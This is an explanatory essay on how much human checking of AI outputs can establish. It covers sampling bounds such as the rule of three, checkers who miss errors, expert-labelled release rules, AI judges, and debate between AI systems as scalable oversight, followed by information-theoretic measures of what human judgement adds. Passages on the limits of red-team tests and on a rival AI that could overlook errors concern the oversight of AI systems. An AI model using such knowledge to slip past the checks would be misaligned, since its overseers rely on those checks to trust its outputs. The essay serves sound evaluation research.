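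Some clean test results are less impressive under the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none in a test of 313 prompts. A clean result on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test the paper reviews, would still be consistent with a harmful-answer rate of 0.14%. At a million such prompts a day, that rate would produce about 1,400 harmful answers daily.

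If the sample contains an error, the company can still make its claim with a larger sample. It needs 473 checks if it finds one error and 628 if it finds two. But it must choose the sample size in advance. If it plans on 299 checks but extends to 473 after finding one error, an AI with a 1% error rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on filters that pick out items for people to review, formally requires the auditor to fix the stopping rule before seeing any verdicts. The paper also warns against using the same verdicts both to improve a filter and to certify it. Likewise, an engineer who fixes the errors in a sample and then rechecks that sample learns little about the AI's other outputs.

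Companies often want to make several claims at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven things that software must get right when it reads a financial document, such as the amount, the currency and the period. If a company shows with 95% confidence that each error rate is below 1%, it can't be 95% confident that all seven are. To be 95% confident in all seven, it can divide the 5% risk of being wrong equally among them. Each claim then needs 492 checks with no errors, instead of 299.

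### Checkers who miss errors

If a checker misses 30% of errors, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time will seem to her to be wrong 0.7% of the time. If she finds no errors in 299 outputs, she can conclude that the rate of errors she would notice is below 1%, so the true rate could be as high as 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%. She can make up for the missed errors by checking more outputs.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks, no errors missed | Clean checks, 30% missed | Clean checks, 50% missed |
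|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 5,990 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this calculation to plan a search for flaws in tests of AI systems. To rule out a flaw that affects 5% of transcripts, they called for checking about 75 transcripts if people read them, assuming people catch 80% of flaws, or about 120 if AI scanners read them, assuming scanners catch half. The second assumption was about right when they tried two scanners on 32 transcripts with a clear flaw of one type, as the scanners caught 15 and 17. With so few transcripts, however, the weaker scanner's true catch rate could be as low as 29%, which would raise the number needed from about 120 to 206.

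The correction also assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss every error. If the AI makes a kind of mistake that she never recognises, as happens when she and the AI share a misconception, then finding no errors puts no upper limit on how common that mistake is.

### Errors that come in groups

Suppose the company checks 30 batches of 10 reports, and errors are clustered because the reports in each batch share a template. Let ρ be the correlation between errors in two reports from the same batch, and let each verdict have variance σ². If the verdicts were uncorrelated, the average of m of them would have variance σ²/m. With correlation, the variance is

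(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. The design effect is 5.5 when m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, so 300 reports give as much information as 300/5.5, or about 55, independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate from the rule of three is therefore about 5.5% instead of 1%.

For a clean sample, 5.5% is the worst case, which arises when a faulty batch typically contains five or six wrong reports. The correlation is also 0.5 if half the batches are either entirely right or entirely wrong and the errors in the other half are independent, but the 300 clean reports would then rule out error rates above 1.9%. A company that doesn't know how its errors are grouped should use 5.5%.

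The company can avoid most of the problem by checking one report from each of 300 batches. It can also pick 300 at random from all the reports the AI has written, as long as it makes claims only about the reports already written. Next month's reports may use a template that wasn't in the sample, and an error in that template could affect all of them.

### Tolerating a rate or a number

The 299 checks are enough whether the AI has produced 10,000 outputs or ten million, unless the company can tolerate only a fixed number of errors.

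| Outputs in total | Clean checks to rule out 1% wrong | Clean checks to rule out 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 260 | about 260 |
| 10,000 | about 290 | about 2,590 |
| 100,000 | about 300 | about 25,900 |

To rule out even a single error, the company would have to check 95% of the outputs.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves that to rule out m errors among N outputs, any valid audit must on average check a number of outputs proportional to N/m, even if the auditor chooses each output based on what she has found so far. In the proof, m errors are scattered at random among the outputs. An auditor who checks T outputs has at most an mT/N chance of finding any of these errors, so she can be confident of ruling them out only once T is a sizeable fraction of N/m.

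The auditor must also check outputs that nobody suspects, as Chang and Zhang showed for papers that no reviewer had nominated. If software flags 5% of outputs as doubtful and people check only those, the company learns nothing about the other 95%. If people also check 299 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs are wrong.

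### One long output

A reader may tolerate no more than one false claim in a report, however long it is. Checking a report is then like ruling out a fixed number of errors, and the work grows with its length. Bańka and Chudziak give the general form of the model behind the hurried analyst's 76%. A report has n claims, f of them false, and someone checks b claims at random. There are C(n, b) ways to choose the b claims, and in C(n − f, b) of them every chosen claim is true. So a faulty report passes with probability

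C(n − f, b) / C(n, b) ≈ e^(−bf/n)

The approximation is good when b is a small share of n. In a report with 80 claims, two of them false, both formulas give 88% for 5 checks. For 40 checks, the approximation gives 37% and the exact formula gives 25%.

Suppose a report is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. For the probability that it is sound to reach at least 80%, a checker must examine 5 claims in a 10-claim report, or 40 in an 80-claim report, and find none false. To reach at least 90%, she must examine 7 of the 10 claims, or 53 of the 80.

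If a manager always checks five claims per report, longer reports pass more often, but passing is weaker evidence that a report is sound. In Bańka and Chudziak's simulations, going from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of reports that passed from 61% to 94% and lowered the probability that a passed report was sound from 82% to 53%. A manager who judged the AI by its pass rate would conclude that the longer reports were better. The probability fell much less, from 82% to 76%, when one in five claims in a faulty report was false at every length, because a checker finds errors more easily when there are more of them.

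The simulations used claims from public benchmarks and treated the benchmarks' labels as the judgments of a checker who never errs, so the results were almost certain to match the formula. They don't show how well people check real AI-written reports. A checker who misses 30% of false claims would have to examine 57 of the 80 claims instead of 40 to reach the same 80%. But an experienced checker would start with the claims that look doubtful or matter most, rather than picking at random, and might need fewer checks than the formula gives.

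### Using expert labels to decide what to release

A company that can't check every AI output may still be able to identify a group of outputs that is safe to release unchecked. Cho and Sun (2026) give a method for doing this in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In the workflow they study, one AI system answers a question and another, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first system can revise its answer for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If an answer reaches the minimum score within that number of rounds, the company releases it. Otherwise, a person does the task.

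The company first runs the workflow on pilot tasks. For each task, it picks one of the minimum scores at random and waits for an answer to reach it. An expert then labels that answer right or wrong. Once experts have labelled the planned number of answers, the company counts how many of them each rule would have released and how many of those were wrong.

Next, an exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the tolerated limit. If the limit is 5% and a rule would have released 100 answers with one error, this probability is 3.7%. That might be enough to approve a single rule, but three minimum scores and ten round limits make 30 rules, and a bad one could look good by luck. Cho and Sun therefore set a stricter standard for each rule to keep the chance of approving any bad rule below 10%. If no other rule has yet passed, a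 rule that allows all ten rounds needs a probability of at most 1.1%, which takes 88 labelled answers without an error. The company adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. If none passes, people do every task.

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. About 11% of answers were still wrong after ten rounds, so the company in this scenario could not release everything. With 1,000 labels, a rule passed the tests in only 3 of 30 repetitions, and the AI handled an average of 2.50% of new questions. With 5,000 labels, that share rose to 24.17%. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

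Relying on the verifier's scores without expert labels worked less well. Releasing answers that scored at least 0.95 five times in a row automated 77% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring a perfect score three times in a row produced no errors but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

The error rate of 1.20% is based on three errors in 250 released answers, so the true rate could be about 3%, which is still within the limit. A bigger concern is that the labels came from the benchmark's answer key rather than experts' everyday judgements. The researchers corrected the key with the help of an AI coding tool and dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't settle. Experts at a real company would have to label such questions too, and would sometimes get them wrong.

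The labels also take a lot of time to produce. If judging an answer takes as long as producing one, a company recovers the time spent on 5,000 labels only after about 20,700 further questions. The method suits a company with a steady stream of similar tasks much better than one with a few hundred.

### Why a small margin is expensive

So many labels are needed partly because a label helps test a rule only if the rule would have released that answer, and strict rules release few answers. Beyond that, the number of labels needed depends on the gap between the rule's true error rate and the tolerated limit.

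With n labels, the standard error of an observed error rate near a limit α is about √(α(1 − α)/n). For a one-sided test at 95% confidence, the observed rate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below α. If the true rate is p, the observed rate will typically be close to p, so the company needs about

n = 1.645² × α(1 − α) / (α − p)²

With a limit of 5%, a rule whose true error rate is 4% needs about 1,285 labels, and a rule whose true rate is 2% needs about 143. The second rule needs one-ninth as many labels because its error rate is three times as far below the limit. With these numbers of labels, each rule has only about an even chance of passing, because the observed error rate will be above the true one about half the time. For a 90% chance, the company needs about 3,700 labels for the first rule and about 320 for the second.

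Cho and Sun found the same pattern in simulations with a limit of 10%. Their method needed 600 labels when the true error rate was five percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was one point below. The gap between the error rate and the limit also explains why, on a harder set of financial questions, 800 labels were never enough to approve the strictest rule under a 5% limit, even though its error rate was 1.48%. Under a 10% limit, it passed in 22 of 30 repetitions. A better AI system therefore saves expert time both by making fewer mistakes and by being easier to approve.

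Cho and Sun prove that, in the worst case, the company can't avoid paying experts by running the AI many more times. They imagine two situations in which the AI always gives the same answer and the verifier always passes it. In one, the experts would find an error rate safely below the limit, and in the other a rate above it. Every AI run looks the same in both, so the company can tell them apart only by using expert labels. Any method that works in all such cases needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(α − p)², however it chooses which answers to label.

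### Asking the AI first

The AI's own verdicts are usually of some use, unlike in the worst case, and can reduce the number of human labels needed. In a method called prediction-powered inference, an AI judge labels every output and people label a random sample. The company then takes the share of outputs the judge marks wrong and corrects it by the average difference between the people's labels and the judge's on the sample. With a true error rate of 5% and plenty of AI labels, a judge that disagrees with people on 1% of outputs cuts the number of human labels to about a fifth, while one that disagrees on 5% doesn't reduce it. In either case, the number still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

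*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail in a way that testing has not yet revealed. In one experiment, it reduced the average number of human labels from 3,045 with people alone to 896. A method that used a measure of the AI's uncertainty to decide when to ask a person needed 3,297. The guarantee requires that every real failure has some chance of reaching a human checker. Otherwise, the AI judge could consistently miss one type of failure without anyone finding out.

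*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing, item by item, whether to ask the AI, a person or both, and for stopping as soon as there is enough evidence. In the paper's simulation, the question is whether 10% or 20% of outputs are faulty. The AI judge is right 80% of the time on both faulty and sound outputs, and people are always right. The method keeps a running total of the evidence, measured here in bits. An AI verdict of "faulty" adds 0.30 bits in favour of 20%, and a person's confirmation adds another 0.70. An AI verdict of "sound" subtracts 0.12 bits. The test stops when the total reaches roughly 7 bits in either direction, which keeps the chance of a wrong conclusion to about 1%. If the outputs run out first, the method uses a fixed test instead.

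In this example, a human check of an output the AI called faulty gives, on average, five to seven times as much information as a check of one it called sound. So it makes sense to ask the AI first and send people mainly the outputs it flags. When a human label cost ten times as much as an AI label, this combined method cost 36% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the AI. The saving rose to 39% when the limit on wrong conclusions was one in 10,000 tests. There was no saving when a human label cost twice as much as an AI label, because using people alone was just as cheap. There was also none at 50 times as much, because the best plan used almost only the AI.

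These savings depend on knowing how often the AI judge errs. If nobody knows, people must first label a pilot sample with enough of both faulty and sound outputs. When 5% of outputs are faulty, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 human labels. The pilot could easily take more labelling than the test saves, unless the company can reuse it for many later tests.

### Does checking have to grow with the work?

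Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI becomes. Liang models a task as a series of E decisions. In a fixed share of them, the AI can't guess what the person wants, so she has to tell it. She also has to divide up the task, check the output and correct mistakes. Each of these activities takes time proportional to E. A better AI reduces the time per decision, perhaps by a factor of ten, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort.

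Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper's simulations start from the same assumptions, so they don't provide independent support. The most important assumption for checking is that learning how far to trust the AI takes an amount of experience proportional to E, because people wouldn't need to check the AI's output if they could fully trust it.

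The sampling results show that a company that can tolerate a fixed error rate doesn't need to check more outputs as its AI does more work. It needs 299 checks that find no errors to rule out an error rate of 1%, whether the AI makes a thousand decisions or a million. Cho and Sun's method likewise needs labels only once, before the company starts releasing answers. The evidence is valid only while the AI and the tasks stay the same. A company that replaces its AI system every month needs a new sample every month, so checking grows with the number of changes.

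Liang's assumption is much more plausible when a single mistake can ruin the whole result. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, all 100 steps succeed only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance that all 100 succeed, the error rate per step must be about 0.1%, and showing this takes about 2,800 checks that find no errors. For 1,000 steps, it takes about 28,000. The same applies to a long report in which readers will tolerate only one false claim. Still, a company that does many such tasks needs to establish the error rate per step only once, so the number of checks per task falls as it does more tasks.

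Even when it takes little work to establish how far an AI can be trusted, the AI may be too unreliable to save people much work. In Cho and Sun's study, people still had to answer about three-quarters of the financial questions after 5,000 labels, because no rule that released more answers had met the error limit. Doubling the number of questions would therefore have doubled their work, as Liang predicts. A better AI system could allow more answers to be released within the limit.

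Liang also accepts that human checking need not grow with the task if software can verify the output, as with a computer-checked proof. Debate between AI systems may be another exception. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which one AI system writes out every step of a computation, and a rival either accepts the result or points to a step it claims is wrong. The human judge examines only that step. For a computation with s steps, she has to read about log₂(s) + 3 bits, which give the disputed step's location, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

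This doesn't contradict the proof that an auditor must check a number of outputs proportional to N/m, because that auditor has to search for the errors herself, while here the rival searches for them. The theory assumes that the rival finds an error whenever there is one and that the judge always rules correctly on the disputed step. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), showed that a fixed amount of human judgement can be enough for computations of any practical length, but left open whether this holds if the judge sometimes errs. If the rival overlooks an error, the judge never sees the faulty step. A company could estimate how often the rival overlooks errors by planting some in computations it has already verified, and the number of tests it needs would not depend on how many computations it runs afterwards.

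## What a human judgement adds to a machine's, in information theory

The sampling results count human verdicts but don't measure how much information each one adds to the AI's answer. A person whose answers always match the AI's adds no information, however accurate she is. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure what a second judgement adds to the first.

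### The human's contribution, given the AI's answer

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, H the human's judgement and A the AI's. The entropy of Y measures the uncertainty about it, and is the average of log2(1/p) over the possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability p. A yes-or-no question with even chances has an entropy of 1 bit. If one answer has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1), or 0.47 bits.

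Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, define the mutual information I(Y;A) as the uncertainty about Y minus the average uncertainty that remains after seeing A. If A is the AI's answer and H is the human's judgement, the human's contribution is the conditional mutual information I(Y;H|A), the further reduction in uncertainty from seeing H once A is known.

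In the first section's example, the person got 800 of 1,000 questions right, the AI got 900 right, and both got the same 60 wrong. If these are yes-or-no questions, half the true answers are yes, and the errors follow the same pattern for both answers, then seeing the AI's answer reduces the uncertainty about the true answer from 1 bit to 0.469, so I(Y;A) is 0.531 bits. The person agrees with the AI on 820 questions, where the AI is right 92.7% of the time, and disagrees on 180, where it is right 77.8% of the time. Knowing whether they agree reduces the average uncertainty further, to 0.447 bits, so the person adds 0.022 bits per question. Her answers alone would provide 0.278 bits, over ten times as much.

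This is an average, and a single judgement can mislead. When the person wrongly disagrees with the AI, her judgement lowers the probability of the true answer from 90% to 77.8%. Wibral and colleagues note that the information from a single observation can therefore be negative, although the average cannot.

They also warn that estimates from limited data are usually biased. With yes-or-no answers, someone who guessed at random would appear to contribute about 1.4/N bits over N questions. For 100 questions, that is 0.014 bits, or two-thirds of the real contribution in the example. One remedy is to shuffle the person's answers among questions to which the AI gave the same answer, and see how often the shuffled answers appear to contribute as much as the real ones. An 80% chance of detecting a contribution of 0.022 bits would require about 320 questions.

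### Why the information from two judges doesn't add up

What two sources reveal together equals what the first reveals plus what the second adds. Information theorists call this the chain rule:

I(Y;H,A) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;H|A)

We can find the last term by applying the same rule to what the truth and the AI's answer together reveal about the human's judgement. The order in which we take them makes no difference, so

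I(H;A) + I(Y;H|A) = I(Y;H) + I(H;A|Y)

Solving for I(Y;H|A) and substituting it into the first equation gives

I(Y;H,A) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;A) + I(H;A|Y) − I(H;A)

The table describes each term in words and gives its value in bits, first for the 1,000 questions and then for equally accurate judges whose errors are unrelated.

| Term | Correlated errors | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| What the human's judgement reveals about the truth | 0.278 | 0.278 |
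| Plus what the AI's answer reveals about the truth | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Plus what one judge's answer reveals about the other's, to someone who knows the truth | 0.064 | 0 |
| Minus what one judge's answer reveals about the other's, to someone who doesn't know the truth | 0.320 | 0.173 |
| What both together reveal about the truth | 0.553 | 0.636 |

Shared errors lower the total here. They add 0.064 bits to the third term, which has a plus sign, but they also make the judges agree more often, and this adds 0.147 bits to the fourth term, which is subtracted. If the judges never made a mistake on the same question, the third term would still be positive, but the fourth would shrink to 0.119 bits and the total would rise to 0.725.

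The two judges' log-likelihood ratios add when their errors are unrelated, but even then their mutual informations with the truth do not. A yes from the person is four times as probable when the truth is yes as when it is no, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of 2 bits. A yes from the AI is nine times as probable, which gives 3.2 bits. If both answer yes, the odds of yes rise by a factor of 36, or 5.2 bits, and the probability of yes is 97.3%. The mutual informations sum to 0.809 bits, but the two judges together provide only 0.636. Judges who are usually right usually agree, so the second answer often repeats information the first already gave. For example, two perfect judges would each provide 1 bit about a yes-or-no question, but still only 1 bit together.

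The log-odds scale measures how strongly a particular verdict favours one answer, and it has no upper limit. It is more useful for deciding whether to trust a given output. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty a source removes on average, so it can't exceed the initial uncertainty. It is more useful for comparing sources over many outputs.

### The most that a chain of checks can reveal

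Suppose a checker passes 80% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If she passes an output, the log odds that it is correct rise by log2(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. If she fails it, they fall by log2(0.9/0.2), or 2.2 bits. For a correct output, her check therefore adds an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.2, or about 2.0 bits.

This average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P(w) is the probability of verdict w for right outputs and Q(w) is its probability for wrong ones, the divergence is

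D(P‖Q) = the sum over all verdicts of P(w) × log2[P(w)/Q(w)]

The divergence is zero if right and wrong outputs get each verdict equally often. Aksu proves that the expected gain in log-odds for a right output equals this divergence. If the checker never failed a right output, the expected gain would be 3.3 bits. Her false alarms reduce it by about 40%, although they only slightly weaken the evidence that a pass provides.

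More checks can increase the total information about the truth, but only up to a limit. Under the data-processing inequality, processing evidence cannot add information about the truth. If every verdict depends only on a body of evidence Z, the verdicts together cannot contain more information about the truth than Z does.

Suppose reviewers judge an AI's data analyses only by reading their logs. The logs show a fault in 60% of wrong analyses and in no right ones. The other 40% of wrong analyses have logs that look the same as those of right ones. A reviewer who notices two-thirds of the visible faults will pass 60% of the wrong analyses, so her pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.7. A second reviewer may notice faults that the first overlooked. But any number of reviewers would still pass the 40% whose faults don't show, so a unanimous pass has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, or 1.3 bits.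 If the AI is right 90% of the time, reading the log can raise confidence in an analysis to at most 95.7%. To raise it further, someone has to look at the data or rerun the analysis.

Aksu's conclusion that checks that re-read the same signal are redundant is too strong for human readers, who rarely extract everything from a document the first time. A complete mathematical proof contains all the evidence needed to settle whether it is valid, so its reviewers are limited by their skill and time rather than by the inequality. A reviewer's background knowledge is also part of the evidence, so a reader from another field can raise the limit by recognising something the other reviewers had no way of knowing.

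### From bits to decisions

A positive contribution in bits doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the 1,000-question example, the AI is more likely to be right even when the person disagrees. Someone who has to answer every question should therefore always follow the AI, and the person's 0.022 bits don't improve accuracy. They help only someone who has another option when the person and the AI disagree, such as not acting. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and not acting scores zero. Acting on all the AI's answers scores 900 − 400, or 500 points. Acting only when the person agrees scores 760 − 240, or 520.

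*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value v(S) of a signal S as the amount by which S reduces the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve. Given the AI's answer A, the human's judgement H contributes v(H,A) − v(A), which is 20 points in the example. If the task is to state a probability for each possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one, v(S) equals the mutual information between S and the truth.

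In their example of a rare disease, one person in 1,000 is ill. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. Among a million patients, the doctor flags 700 of the 1,000 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a patient flagged by the doctor has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of a patient flagged by the AI. But both flag 490 ill patients and only about 100 healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

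Suppose a hospital treats patients who are at least 50% likely to be ill, because treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating an ill one does good. Neither the doctor's judgement nor the AI's ever leads to treatment on its own, so either one alone has no practical value. Together they lead to 490 useful treatments and 100 harmful ones. Measured in bits, though, either judgement alone removes 33% of the uncertainty about who is ill, and the two together remove 59%. The second judgement therefore adds slightly less information than the first, even though no one is treated without it.

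Amin and colleagues prove that the value an AI adds to a human's judgement, divided by its value alone, can be any number from zero upwards. This ratio is close to zero if the AI reads the same X-ray as an expert and reaches its conclusion from the same features. An AI's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help a particular expert, and the same is true of an expert's accuracy and how much she would add to the AI.

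These values assume that the decision-maker uses the signals as well as possible. For several common measures of loss, including squared error, Amin and colleagues show that the actual benefit of AI advice equals its value given what the human knows, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty exceeds that value, the advice makes decisions worse.

### Measuring it in data

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a way to estimate such values from records of decisions. To find out what people add to an AI system, they train one statistical model to predict the truth from the AI's predictions alone, and another to predict it from both the AI's predictions and the people's decisions. For each case, they find the best decision under each model and compare the payoffs. The average difference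 is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from also seeing the people's decisions.

They applied this framework to an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Participants gave a probability that each video was fake, first unaided and then after seeing an AI system's prediction. The full set of information consisted of the people's decisions, the AI's predictions and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the available information value, and unaided people's decisions held about 15%. (The AI also classified about 65% of videos correctly, but this is a coincidence.)

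After people had seen the AI's predictions, their decisions held only about 30% of the value, compared with 65% if they had copied the AI. General overconfidence or underconfidence can't explain the loss, because the ideal decision-maker would correct for it. Some of the loss may have occurred because people meant different things by "70%", and the method treats all such answers alike.

These figures measure each set of decisions separately, so they don't show what people add to the AI. People's 15% could duplicate part of the AI's 65% or be entirely new. People and the AI do seem to have relied on different features. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's decisions than to the AI's, which suggests that the AI had already made better use of that information.

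Guo and colleagues directly measured the human contribution for chest X-rays by comparing five AI models with radiologists' written reports as predictors of two blood tests for heart problems. For every model, the reports and the model's predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked. However, this result concerns how well the reports predict the blood tests, which the radiologists were not necessarily trying to do.

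The same researchers tested whether more complementary information leads to better decisions. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing the prediction of one of two AI models. Both models were off by about 14% on average, but one used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. An ideal decision-maker who already had people's estimates could have reduced the average error by 4.6 percentage points with that model and by 2.0 with the other. The actual reductions were 6.2 and 6.0 points, larger than the ideal ones because people's own estimates were worse than what an ideal decision-maker could have inferred from them. The difference between the models almost disappeared. It was larger among people who also saw which features gave the AI information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points.

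### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A human's judgement can add information in two ways. She may know something the AI doesn't, or her judgement may be informative only when combined with the AI's. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second case with two random bits and a truth that depends on whether they differ. Similarly, when a hall light has a switch at each end, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it.

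Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), separates these forms. It divides the information from two sources into what both provide (redundant), what only one provides (unique) and what only the combination provides (synergistic):

I(Y;H) = redundant + unique to the human

I(Y;A) = redundant + unique to the AI

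I(Y;H,A) = redundant + unique to the human + unique to the AI + synergistic

The information a human's judgement adds once the AI's answer is known, I(Y;H|A), is the sum of her unique information and the synergistic information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that there are only three equations for four unknowns. The equations determine the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the size of either, and *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that both can be present at once.

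For the two judges with unrelated errors, this difference is 0.173 bits, and redundancy could be anything from 0.173 to 0.278. The human's contribution of 0.105 bits is entirely unique at the lower end of that range and entirely synergistic at the upper end. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(Y;H) and I(Y;A), which gives 0.278 and leaves the human with no unique information. An argument for this rule is that anyone with the AI's answers could match her accuracy by reversing one in eight of them at random, so her answers alone are no better than a degraded copy of the AI's. But her answers add information to the AI's, which a degraded copy would not, and that seems a good reason to say she has some unique information.

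Researchers have argued about how to define redundancy since 2010. Williams and Beer's measure compares how much information each source provides about each possible outcome and takes the smaller amount. Suppose one person sees a coin toss, another sees a separate toss, and the question is how both coins landed. Each person provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure finds 1 bit of redundancy, even though the tosses are independent. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure does not fully capture redundancy because it does not distinguish between sources that provide the same information and sources that only provide the same amount.

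*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that zero is not the only reasonable answer for the coins. If both land heads, each person can rule out two tails. This shared knowledge amounts to 0.4 bits, which one of the newer measures counts as redundant.

No definition of redundancy can have all the properties people want, because some of them are incompatible. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose redundancy is never negative, two independent sources have none about the question of what both of them show, and redundancy never increases when the question becomes less detailed. Then independent sources can't have redundant information about anything. But suppose a prize is awarded only if two independent coins both land heads. When both land tails, either coin alone shows that there is no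 prize, and many people would call that redundant.

The problems get worse with three sources, such as a person and two AI systems. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that a measure based on decisions cannot be extended to more than two sources in Williams and Beer's framework without making at least one part negative. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that the parts can add up to more than the total.

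An organisation deciding whether to employ a checker can ignore this dispute, because the unique and synergistic parts add up to 0.105 bits under every definition. The distinction matters if the AI might become unavailable, because the synergistic part would then be lost and only the person's unique information would remain.

Riedl and Rosas argue that people working with AI do produce synergy. They cite a study in which people did better with AI assistance than alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. On the hardest questions, people working alone rarely had the answer either. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI reminds someone of a fact she knew but hadn't used. This depends on defining H as the answer she gives alone. If H included everything she knows, the forgotten fact would be information unique to her.

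### The person as a channel

A person can contribute only what she manages to express. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models someone who gives feedback to an AI system as a two-stage communication channel. First she forms a judgement about what she wants, and then she puts it into words or a rating. Each stage has a limited capacity in bits, and by the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information than the smaller of the two capacities.

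In human checking, the second stage often has the lower capacity. An expert may know exactly which step of an analysis is wrong and why, but a form that allows only "pass" or "fail" lets her express at most 1 bit. The experts in the *EduPanel* test, for instance, noticed more errors than their revisions showed.

Cao uses a result called Fano's inequality to show how limited capacity leads to errors. If the AI has to work out which of M equally likely things a person wants, and her feedback carries C bits, the AI will be wrong with a probability of at least

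1 − (C + 1) / log2(M)

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the lower limit on the error is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get the error below this limit. In the proof, however, the AI receives only one piece of feedback about each thing the person wants. If the person can answer several questions about the same thing, the information adds up, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of the 1,024 possibilities. The limit applies to a new case that gets one brief verdict, however many verdicts people have given on other cases.

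Liang also counts human input in bits, but looks at instructions instead of feedback. If a task requires 1,000 yes-or-no choices and the AI can infer 950 of them, the person has to supply 50 bits.

### Credit for a text and credit for a check

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) try to measure the human share of a finished text in a similar way. They start with the text's surprisal, which is log2(1/p), where p is the probability that an AI model would produce exactly that text. They then calculate how much the surprisal falls when the model also has the person's input, and divide that reduction by the original surprisal to get the human share. If a text has a surprisal of 200 bits without the input and 50 bits with it, the human share is 75%.

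In the researchers' tests, the measure was highest when people supplied a full draft for the AI to polish, and lower when they supplied only a summary, a title or a subject. In 96% of 1,500 comparisons, it matched human annotators' judgements of which of two texts had the larger human contribution, though the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate this measure. They asked AI models to write a news article from a title and to include eight random identification codes. The codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt and easy to predict with it, so the measure counts them as a large human contribution although they add nothing to the article. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when the evaluator saw the prompt without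 the codes. The measure also can't distinguish a prompt a person wrote from one she copied from another AI system.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, compare a document with what an AI model would write from the task description alone. They extract the document's content, have the model rebuild the document from less and less of that content, and record how much they must remove before the result is no more surprising than the model's own attempt. This measure gives more credit for ideas than for wording. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted mathematics, doubts that any percentage split between human and AI is useful, because its meaning isn't stable unless one specifies what it measures.

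None of these measures counts a careful check that finds no errors. Suppose an AI system writes a report from a one-line request. One person approves it unread, while another spends a day comparing every figure with its source, finds no errors and changes nothing. The text is the same in both cases, so the method of Xie and colleagues gives both people the same share. The method of Sharma and colleagues gives both a score close to zero, because the model would have written the same report anyway.

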